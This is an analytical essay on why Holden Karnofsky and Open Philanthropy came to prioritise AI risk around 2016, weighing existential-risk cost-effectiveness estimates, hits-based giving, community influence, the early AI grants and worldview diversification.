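Other people later made similar calculations more carefully. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) tested the common belief that extinction matters only to people who think it good to create happy lives. Many philosophers instead hold a "person-affecting" view, on which improving people's lives is good but creating additional happy people adds little or nothing. This is an extreme version of the doubt that Karnofsky expressed with his painting. Lewis pointed out that 7.6 billion early deaths would still be a disaster on this view.

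He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk by a hundredth. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. He thought this was good value compared with extra health care in rich countries, but worse than the best charities in poor countries.

The $9,200 average makes the project look worse than it is. Lewis also estimated that the $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or roughly $3,000 each. The $9,200 is apparently higher because it averages the cost per year of life over many runs of the model, and that cost is enormous in runs where the project achieves very little. A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the lower figure, though it is still about 30 times the cost of saving a year of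 life with bed nets.

Shulman, who had advised Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Thornley asked what governments should do. They objected to using the loss of future people to persuade governments that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad. Most citizens don't believe this argument, and it "overshoots", because a government that acted on it would have to impose huge sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation.

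They used ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They estimated that the United States could spend less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of just under nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. This spending would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

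American agencies value safety measures by how much people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life saved. At that value the programme would be worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for benefits that arrive at the end of the decade. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, which is well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley thought a reduction of 0.5 points was a better guess, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

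This is a strong argument for government spending on catastrophic risks in general, but a weaker one for Open Philanthropy's decision. Only about $10 billion of the budget would go to AI, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. Also, if the programme saved five million lives worldwide, each would cost $80,000. That is far less than the $7 million a government pays to save a life, but far more than a donor can pay elsewhere, for example by buying bed nets.

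Scott Alexander made the point for a general audience in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). Going by the dates in Cotra's report, he told readers under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they knew. He saw no need to persuade them first to care about the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias makes a similar case in *What's Long-Term About "Longtermism"?* for reducing existential risk "without big philosophy ideas".

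In a quick calculation, Alexander also equated a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse with saving 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could do for about $30 million. He thought people working on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million with that money, so longtermists and other donors would seldom face a choice on which they disagreed.

### The case that future people are needed

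The forecaster Eli Lifland was suspicious that people who cared equally about the future and people who ignored it should end up with the same priority. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared the cost of saving one present life, or doing something equally good, in several ways:

| Cause | Rough cost per present life or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
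| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's global health charities | $4,500 |

AI comes first, which seems to refute his own title. But Lifland didn't trust the numbers enough to rely on a twelvefold advantage over bed nets. For AI he had started from an old estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years, and that AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the century:

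$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.10) = $375

If the risk were 0.1%, as in the calculation for 2016, the same spending would save a life for every $37,500. Lifland also replied to Alexander that paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is the same rate as paying $3 billion for a reduction of one in 10,000. That rate was only three times the maximum that a proposed fund for such work had planned to pay, and such estimates could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three.

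In the comments, Lifland collected objections that people at Open Philanthropy had made on Twitter. Muehlhauser wrote that tractability was low, especially for AI, so "valuing future people may be needed, at least to beat bednets". Moskovitz, whose money was at stake, seems to have been less convinced. He did not think there was a "slam dunk argument" for needing future people, because on Lifland's figures work on existential risk was still 4 to 20 times better without counting them. Muehlhauser agreed if the estimates were right, but thought that the available AI grants would reduce the risk by much less than 80,000 Hours had supposed. Berger had similar doubts.

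Their comments are better evidence about 2022 than about 2016, partly because the first researchers in a field can often start with the easiest problems. Another commenter, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but that donors giving after tens of billions might get 10 to 100 times less for their money. He thought making existential risk the top priority probably required valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. In 2016, AI safety had received little besides Musk's $10 million, so it was still near the start of these diminishing returns. The case based on people alive today was therefore at its strongest when Karnofsky made his decision, provided that early research on such an unfamiliar problem could achieve anything.

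A donor who ignored future generations but cared about chickens could accept everything in Karnofsky's case for AI and still rank it below animal welfare. Lifland's $450 estimate for animal welfare depended heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts, and several commenters thought the true cost was far lower. Karnofsky himself had said in 2014 that he would have been far more interested in animal welfare without his concern for future generations.

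Alexander replied to Lifland that nobody had good answers to questions like this, and that most people's priorities did not come from such calculations. His own longtermism amounted to the idea that extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". This view gives the future some weight, though much less than Bostrom does. Lifland welcomed the reply but pointed out that Alexander had not mentioned this view in his original post.

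MacAskill raised a different problem in a comment on Alexander's post. He thought any agreement about AI between longtermists and people focused on the present was "a very fragile state of affairs". People who cared only about the present generation might learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk was worth taking, and try to build it faster. They would also have less reason to worry about AI locking in bad values for centuries. So concern for future people affects what kind of AI work a donor supports, as well as how much. Karnofsky's interest in permanent effects fits more easily with MacAskill's view than with counting only present lives.

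### How much the future has to count

The estimates of Lewis, Lifland, and Shulman and Thornley are easier to compare if they all use the same unit, the cost of saving one person alive today anywhere in the world:

| Estimate | Spending | Reduction in risk, in percentage points | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI only | $3 billion | 0.1 | $375 |
| Illustration for 2016, better guess | $100 million | 0.001 | $1,350 |
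| Illustration for 2016, worse guess | $100 million | 0.0001 | $13,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred guess | $400 billion | 0.5 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious guess | $400 billion | 0.1 | $80,000 |
| Lewis, all extinction risks | $1 billion | 0.00013 | about $100,000 |

The highest cost is more than 250 times the lowest, although every row covers only present people. Some of the gap comes from comparing different dangers and programmes, but much of it comes from different guesses about how far money reduces risk. So two donors who agreed completely about ethics could easily disagree about whether to fund AI safety.

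The moral premise needed to beat bed nets is modest compared with these differences. Preventing extinction would have to be worth about 30 times as much as saving everyone alive today on Lewis's figures, and only about four times as much on the worse guess for 2016. A fair comparison would also count the long-run benefits of bed nets, which Karnofsky had argued might be large, so the true multiples are somewhat higher, though still tiny compared with Bostrom's.

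Even people who give future lives full weight may not be justified in using much larger multiples. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous you think the world is, the less you gain by saving it from any one danger, because something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, so avoiding extinction now is worth about v/r. This is the value of 100 centuries if the risk is 1% per century, but of five if it is 20%.

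Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It lowers the probability of extinction by f × r, and each unit of probability is worth v/r, so the risk cancels out:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the world is safe or dangerous. This benefit is large but not astronomical. Bostrom's result follows if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Some people expect AI to bring this about if the first powerful systems are safe. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this way, and a donor who relies on it needs evidence that it will, as well as a moral view.

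Thorstad's argument weakens the astronomical waste argument more than it weakens the case for Karnofsky's decision. If each century is worth about as much as the lives of everyone now alive, then even with a risk of 20% per century, preventing extinction is worth five times as much as those lives. Karnofsky had suggested the same multiple to Beckstead. It is enough to justify the decision on the worse of the two guesses for 2016, but not on Lewis's figures, or for someone as doubtful about tractability as Muehlhauser was in 2022.

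Karnofsky later answered the question more directly in *Debating Myself on Whether "Extra Lives Lived" Are as Good as "Deaths Prevented"*, a post on Cold Takes. He wrote that he was convinced of the importance of risks like those from advanced AI mostly because he thought they were "really, really big and really, really neglected". He would consider them worth working on even with much more modest estimates of how many people they might affect. He was less sure about this if the risks were very small, and he still had very mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing a death.

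This supports the empirical explanation, but his view of the danger had changed by the time he gave it. In 2016 he thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He may have needed some concern for future people to justify prioritising AI risk then, and stopped needing it as he came to think the risk was large.

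## Feedback loops, unusual ideas and the influence of the effective altruism community

Karnofsky's long-standing doubt about tractability was partly about method. In 2012 he objected to acting on a complex theory that nobody could test, and learning more about machine learning does not answer that objection. In the longer account that Open Philanthropy linked to in September 2016, he wrote that he had also changed his mind about what kinds of project tend to succeed, and about the effective altruists who had first told him about AI risk. Neither change requires caring more about future generations.

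### Why he had insisted on feedback loops

In 2007 Karnofsky thought anyone's unaided reasoning was extremely unreliable. He expected good ideas to come from feedback loops, and he thought long experience of trial and error gave people useful intuitions they could not easily explain. In his view, society as a whole learned in a similar way through competition, because people copied whatever visibly worked.

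Charities mostly lack this kind of correction. A restaurant with bad food loses customers, but a charity whose programme does nothing can keep its donors for decades, because the donors don't use its services. Karnofsky hoped GiveWell would give charities better feedback by measuring their results and publishing its reasoning for anyone to criticise.

By this standard AI risk was one of the least promising causes, since nobody can learn to prevent the end of the world by trial and error. SI's supporters seemed to rely almost entirely on argument, and Karnofsky thought people who worked that way rarely achieved much. SI's staff also seemed to think they might build an AGI themselves, well before anyone else, which made him trust their judgement even less.

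GiveWell's own work helped weaken his confidence in the rule. Measuring charities' results proved much harder than he had expected, which should have made him more pessimistic about them. But on visits to charities abroad, he saw fewer problems than he had expected, even at nonprofits he had not come to inspect.

### Hits-based giving

GiveWell Labs began by studying the history of philanthropy, including 100 claimed successes. Karnofsky was surprised by how impressive many of them were, and by how often projects had succeeded roughly as their funders first intended, with little trial and error.

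He turned this into a policy in *Hits-based Giving*, which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, a month before the decision on AI. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous successes could make up for the failures. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when the subject was too controversial for most funders.

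Karnofsky thought that a funder looking for hits should not demand strong evidence, because ideas with strong evidence usually have funding already. He also thought it should not defer to most experts, though he saw it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. He wanted a few well-informed people to make the decisions, since a compromise among many people tends to be safe and unremarkable. He did not expect to justify every grant in writing.

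AI risk fitted this policy well, but so do many bad ideas, and Karnofsky acknowledged a real risk of being overconfident and badly informed. The policy removed several objections to funding AI safety but gave no reason to fund it. He had to find that reason by studying the cause itself, which by April 2016 he had been doing for over two years. He probably developed the policy with AI partly in mind, since the post used AI risk as an example of a subject on which Open Philanthropy could not document all its thinking.

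### What the history of successes can show

Lists of famous successes suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the projects that worked and forget the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each speculative grant costs $1 million, that each hit saves a million lives, and that a historian has found ten hits:

| Grants made in total | Share that were hits | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
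| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |

The historian's list would be the same in every row, even though the money was spent very well in the first row and badly in the last.

Karnofsky's answer was that many of the hits came from a few of the largest foundations, which a well-informed person could have named in advance. This makes it less likely that he had picked a few lucky foundations from thousands. But each large foundation makes many grants, and he would also have needed to know how many of those failed or did harm. The Rockefeller Foundation, for instance, also funded eugenics research. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post from December 2018, proposed testing this more directly by going through past funders' grants and counting the hits.

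Survivorship bias is less of a problem for the claim that risky giving is worthwhile on average. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves even 1% of the credit for saving a billion lives, that is equivalent to saving ten million, enough to make up for many failures. But a funder choosing between AI and other speculative causes also needs to recognise likely successes in advance, and a list of past successes gives little evidence about whether anyone can.

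Karnofsky also pointed to Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the American military's research agency. He thought all three had produced great value through risky, long-term investments with very little competition or accountability. But researchers who are free from competition can still get feedback. An engineer at Bell Labs could find out that a transistor design was bad by testing it. AI safety researchers can test parts of their work too, for example by checking whether a program tampers with its reward, but they cannot safely test whether a method will control a system far more capable than any that exists. These examples are good evidence that patient funders can succeed without quick profits, but weaker evidence that researchers can succeed without experiments.

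Karnofsky drew his most surprising evidence from the history of ideas. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who pioneered utilitarianism, used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, including support for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky would have expected this method to produce many views that look foolish today, but he had found no obvious examples.

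One candidate is the Panopticon, a prison design that Bentham spent years promoting, in which inmates could never tell whether an inspector was watching them. Many people now see it as a model of oppression. Bentham is also famous partly because later generations came to agree with him. Thomas Malthus, too, reasoned from simple premises, and he concluded that population would always press against the food supply, but food production soon began two centuries of extraordinary growth. Bentham's successes were mostly moral conclusions, whereas the case for working on AI depended heavily on predictions.

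Karnofsky tried to allow for survivorship bias among scientists by noting those who had contributed to more than one field, since a lucky guess is unlikely to happen twice. Immanuel Kant did early work in astronomy, and the chemist Svante Arrhenius studied the greenhouse effect. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer than he expected. One was Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted vitamin C as a medical treatment. Karnofsky did most of this reading in his own time and kept no good records of it, so nobody can check how representative his examples were.

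Even allowing for survivorship bias, Karnofsky thought such cases were frequent and important enough to be worth trying to imitate. This was a moderate change from July 2014, when he knew of few great successes by people acting on theories about the distant future. He still thought feedback loops were very valuable, and that even the effective altruists who most impressed him gave them too little weight. He also still defended GiveWell's top charities as a choice for people with little time to investigate.

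The change in method could also have affected how much the far future counted in Karnofsky's decisions. He had long distrusted simple arguments with startling conclusions, and Bostrom's astronomical waste essay, at about five pages, was one of his main examples. By 2016 he thought such arguments deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. This could have led him to give more weight to Bostrom's conclusion even if he valued future people the same as before. But when he listed arguments of this kind that had impressed him, he named Bentham's views and the cases for working on AI, immigration and land use, and did not mention Bostrom's essay.

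The organisation has since restored some feedback to its method. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which replaced the 2016 article, requires grantees to have clear goals and asks staff to forecast a grant's chances and track the results. It also warns that the organisation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which was Karnofsky's worry in 2011. The successes it lists are in protein design, housing reform and the treatment of hens, where outsiders can see results such as a Nobel Prize or a new law. AI safety is not on the list, but that does not mean the AI grants have failed, because their main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe, which is hard to observe.

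### How he came to trust effective altruists

Karnofsky liked the people who introduced him to AI risk in 2007, including Shulman. They wrote mostly about rationality, and he enjoyed their explicit, argumentative style. But they had few achievements that impressed him, and in his experience they were often hard to work with and bad at running organisations. They suspected that he rejected their arguments just because the conclusions sounded absurd. He accepted that this might have been a factor, even a major one, though he had tried hard to guard against it.

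He also worried that he might be giving their arguments too much weight because these people seemed to "speak my language", so he tried to become more like people who had accomplished more. He expected this to make him less interested in the community's ideas.

Instead, the more he learned about the topics, the closer he moved to the community's views. He met more of its members after moving to San Francisco and on trips to Britain in 2014 and 2015. He found that the staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute seldom argued from tiny probabilities, and that Shulman examined evidence about as critically as GiveWell did. Some of the community's organisations lasted longer and ran better than he had predicted. He also decided that very successful people were often too busy to think carefully about subjects outside their work, and that their good habits could not make up for this.

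AI was one of the biggest reasons for his new respect for effective altruists, who he now thought had spotted an important problem years before almost anyone else. But he also wrote that this growing respect made him more inclined to believe their arguments about AI. Someone who reasons this way can easily count the same evidence twice. The reception of Bostrom's book gave him a separate reason to take AI risk seriously, so the argument was not entirely circular, though he acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced each other.

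He had another reason to trust the community's judgement. Open Philanthropy had applied its own criteria and chosen farm animal welfare and biosecurity, two causes that effective altruists also favoured. This is some evidence that their enthusiasm predicts what a careful investigation will find. But some of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to the community, so the two groups could easily have made the same mistakes. Also, in 2016 Open Philanthropy had judged these causes promising but could not yet know whether the work would succeed.

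### Friends, housemates and advisers

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether his views had changed simply because his social circle had. He thought this was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy and knew many more effective altruists than Karnofsky did. He said his other housemates were sympathetic to the movement's goals but not closely involved. He saw few other effective altruists socially, though he worked with many.

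This estimate covers only part of the influence of Karnofsky's friends. Amodei, Steinhardt and Olah, whose list of open problems supported his forecast, were his friends, and friends in the field had told him that Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. He did not hide this, but it means that people he knew personally supplied much of the evidence for the decision, whatever the effect of his wider social life.

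The ties were even closer by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a large grant to OpenAI that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Amodei and Christiano were then OpenAI researchers as well as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant's web page, and wrote that existing informal relationships between the two organisations would help them communicate.

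These facts would look bad in a court or a government agency, where officials normally step aside from decisions that benefit their friends. Karnofsky had explained in April 2016 that he would not follow that rule because the people whose judgement he most valued were often his friends, and refusing their advice could mean missing the best projects. He proposed instead to tell decision-makers about personal ties, look hard for opposing views, and consult colleagues without such ties. A month later he still listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations about AI.

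Karnofsky knew many effective altruists for years without adopting their view of AI, and he published his critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, a year after attending its conference. After 2013 he met more effective altruists, but he also met more AI researchers and saw how people received Bostrom's book. Any of these could have changed his mind, so the timing does not show how much his friends influenced him.

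Amodei's role is just as hard to interpret. He had worked with Karnofsky when both were sceptical, doing the mathematics for the 2011 post on expected value and arguing against Yudkowsky in 2013, so their friendship did not always make Karnofsky more concerned about AI. They may have persuaded each other later, or each may have changed his mind separately because of the same evidence.

Outsiders now have less information for judging such cases. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still requires staff to report relevant relationships internally before a grant is approved. But in August 2017 the organisation generally stopped publishing them and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a reasonable concern, but the change makes an echo chamber harder to detect from outside.

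### Outside accounts of the community

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argued that leading effective altruists cared about existential risk from the start but presented the movement to the public as a way to help the poor. Many people assume instead that effective altruists began with global poverty and discovered AI later. Gleiberman spent four years observing the movement's online forums without taking part, and based the paper on 4,836 documents.

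In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, recommended that a new careers organisation talk in public about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". The movement's organisers later described their recruitment as a funnel, with many newcomers at the top and a few highly committed people at the bottom. Gleiberman argued that vague phrases like "doing good" formed a "credibility bridge" between the two groups, because they could refer to bed nets for newcomers and AI for committed members.

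Karnofsky does not fit this pattern well. He heard about AI risk in the year he co-founded GiveWell, so nobody recruited him with talk of bed nets and kept AI risk from him until later. If anything, GiveWell's reputation helped the movement attract other people.

Another of Gleiberman's points fits Karnofsky better. New members learned to take unusual ideas seriously, but Gleiberman argued that in practice this meant one particular set of ideas. Karnofsky's new respect for arguments that make people uncomfortable could have had the same effect, although he also applied it to immigration and land use, which have little to do with AI.

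*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes what grew out of this community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The group sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university group, chooses a career in AI risk, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers on the community's forums.

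*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to challenge it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. Hits-based giving probably encouraged this reliance on trust, because it called for staff to form "high-trust" relationships with the best-informed people in a field.

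Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe happened after 2016, so it cannot have caused Karnofsky's change of mind, though his change of mind may have partly caused it. In September 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the growth of the effective altruism community, with Beckstead in charge. He had just described that community as the best place to find informed critics who shared his goals. Once Open Philanthropy was paying many of these people, their agreement became weaker evidence that its views were right.

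Ahmed and colleagues call understanding this culture "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims. It helps outsiders judge how much independent evidence they have. If six friends discuss a forecast for months and then agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers who worked separately. This is a good reason to put less confidence in Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, especially for readers who could not see the list behind it.

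But the history of a belief cannot show whether it is true. Suppose a woman believes that smoking causes cancer only because she grew up among doctors. The evidence about smoking would be the same if she had grown up among tobacco farmers. Sceptics have social circles and interests too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, who argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. If they are right, social factors also partly explain those scientists' silence.

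### How mistaken he thought he had been

Karnofsky distinguished between having been wrong and having been "mistaken". By "mistaken" he meant that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had held his views for bad reasons, such as stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status people, or a failure to understand the arguments. He did not think this had happened, though he knew of no good way to check. He remembered discussing the arguments at length with their defenders, understanding the basic logic, and changing his mind gradually as he saw new evidence. He accepted that some people had informed themselves better with similar effort and had reasonably disagreed with him.

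This seems mostly fair, but Karnofsky could probably have tested one belief earlier. For years he assumed that experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI. GiveWell did not systematically ask them until 2014, when interviews with just three professors raised serious doubts about that assumption. He could have arranged similar conversations in 2011, when he was already spending more time on SI. But GiveWell was small then, and he was studying AI mostly in his spare time.

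Karnofsky hoped to recognise the next cause like AI risk faster, so he planned to spend more time on strange but important ideas, and to require less proof that experts had ignored an idea rather than found something wrong with it. A funder who does this will notice some real dangers sooner, but will also spend more time and money on imaginary ones. Karnofsky still sympathised with people who held his old views, and thought it very possible that his new ones were just as flawed.

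## How the money was divided after 2016

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, before Karnofsky announced the new priority. It published the amount, its reasons and its doubts for each of the main early grants, so outsiders can compare its spending with his stated beliefs.

### The first AI grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had $6 million of Musk's money to award in its first research competition. Open Philanthropy staff read applications with Amodei's help and decided that some promising ones would fail for lack of money. They added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the judges considered among the strongest. Open Philanthropy said it also wanted to keep able researchers from giving up on the subject after losing in the field's first formal competition for mainstream academics. Its staff admitted that the research might prove useless, and that some of the projects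 would probably have found money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI much more thoroughly in 2016. MIRI chose five of its recent results for review, most of them about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind it. Open Philanthropy summed up their impression by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also thought such work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made AI a priority.

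The staff therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, and gave MIRI $500,000. They thought their assessment might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the research. They also wanted to recognise MIRI for being among the first to describe the value alignment problem in detail, and its senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But they believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviewers' verdict was weak evidence about the quality of the research, though a group doing poor work could make the same prediction.

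A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was about half of MIRI's budget, and two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed one of the five results very positively. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that SI's claims lacked such endorsements from impressive outsiders. On balance the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought the case much stronger that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

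Russell received $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on these risks, and its staff had found that philanthropists who succeeded in building new fields had often paid for academic centres. They also recorded a forecast that outsiders could check, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

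By far the largest of these grants went to OpenAI, which had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered a partnership. OpenAI would get $30 million to spend on any of its work, and Karnofsky would join its board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by arguing that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

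| Recipient | Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | up to 3 years |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but it is much harder to tell whether the partnership made AI safer. OpenAI was putting most of its effort into advancing the technology, so the grant may also have helped speed up AI development.

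These five grants total about $41 million, and Open Philanthropy did not mention future generations in explaining any of them. This omission is weak evidence about its values, because the staff treated the cause's importance as settled and referred readers to Karnofsky's earlier posts. But the grants do show how much his forecast mattered once he had chosen the cause, since it counted against MIRI's theoretical research and in favour of a laboratory that might build transformative AI itself.

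### Splitting a budget between outlooks

In *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would not put all its money behind AI or any other single cause. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can mix morals, facts and opinions about method in ways that are hard to separate.

The difficulty is that one worldview's causes usually seem to be far better value than another's. Karnofsky compared bed nets, which saved a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns to free hens from cages, which he estimated gave a hen an equivalent benefit for about one cent. The campaigns are 10,000 times better value if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, but they achieve nothing if hens don't matter at all. The two would be equally good only by coincidence.

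His first reason for splitting the money anyway was that extra money achieves less and less. He guessed that giving ten times as much to causes like AI risk and farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. If this holds at every scale, doubling the money would do about 1.23 times as much good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder has $100 million and two outlooks, one favouring AI safety and the other global health. Let the good that $50 million would do in global health be 1 unit, and assume that returns diminish in the same way in both:

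| Good done by $50 million in AI safety | All $100 million to AI safety | $50 million to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1,232 | 1,001 |

The even split does more good as long as AI safety looks less than about 4.3 times as good as global health. The case for splitting is stronger with more outlooks. Karnofsky's own example had ten outlooks, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money evenly would do 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best one would do 10.

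Anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument would be in the bottom row of the table or far beyond it, and would have no reason of this kind to split the money. Karnofsky acknowledged that the reasoning fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that some people would bet on the far future even if their arguments were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the value would be so great if they were right. He said that his own uncertainty was different, and that he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value. Seven months after the decision on AI, he still opposed dividing the money solely by which worldview had the highest estimated value.

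Karnofsky's second reason was closer to a principle of fairness. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever got the money would fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns fall steeply. On his assumption about returns, the person who became rich would lose at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more.

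Supporting several causes also had practical benefits. Staff who know several causes can move money quickly if they change their minds, and a funder backing ten long shots has a better chance of learning from a success than one backing a single long shot. Karnofsky did not think any of this applied to an individual giving $100,000 a year, whose donations are too small to run into diminishing returns.

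### Where AI went in the 2018 budget

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's rough plan for applying this principle. He thought three worldviews mattered most. Under the "long-termist" worldview, grants are judged by how much they improve civilisation's chances of a good long-term future. Under the two "near-termist" worldviews, they are judged by the good they do within about 50 years, and the two differ over whether to count animals. Each worldview would get its own share of the money, which he called a bucket.

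He listed AI risk under the long-termist bucket, along with pandemics and work to prevent war between major powers. He thought this bucket would probably get more than half of all the money Open Philanthropy would ever advise on. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, and policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. The rest was undecided, and Tuna and Moskovitz would have the final say.

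Karnofsky found it hard to explain the 10%. One of his reasons was that if he knew less about AI, he would instinctively distrust a philanthropist who gave nothing to known ways of helping the poor. His fellow board members Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld mostly did not share this reasoning, but they agreed that such an allocation was important.

The plan also contains the clearest evidence that Karnofsky's view of the future had changed. He recalled his 2014 argument that most of the people we can help have not been born yet, and wrote that he had since come to place "substantially more weight" on it. He gave several reasons:

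- The people who seemed to him most thoughtful about effective altruism tended to favour it.
- He now saw a chance of well over 10% that civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, would become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much safer from catastrophe.
- He saw a similar chance that he would eventually decide that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than the present lives it would save.
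- He had come to believe that there was important and neglected work to do, mostly on global catastrophic risks.

Only the third is about morality, and it is a prediction of what he might come to believe. He still intuitively favoured improving the lives of people who would exist anyway over creating more people. If he had simply multiplied a 10% chance by a trillionfold difference, preventing extinction would have been 100 billion times as important as the present lives at stake, and he would have had no reason to keep the other buckets.

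Karnofsky's definition of long-termism also suggests that his methods had changed more than his values. Its moral requirement was to value creating a happy person at least 1% as much as raising someone else's wellbeing from low to high. He probably met that standard already in January 2014, when he guessed that creating a happy person was worth a fifth as much as saving a life. The definition also required being comfortable acting on claims about how philanthropy might affect a vast future civilisation, and in 2014 he had been very uncomfortable with such claims.

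Karnofsky did not say when in those three and a half years the change happened. If most of the change came before May 2016, it could have contributed to the decision on AI. But he did not include it among the three changes of mind he described that September, and he did much of the work on worldviews in 2017, which suggests that a good part of it came later.

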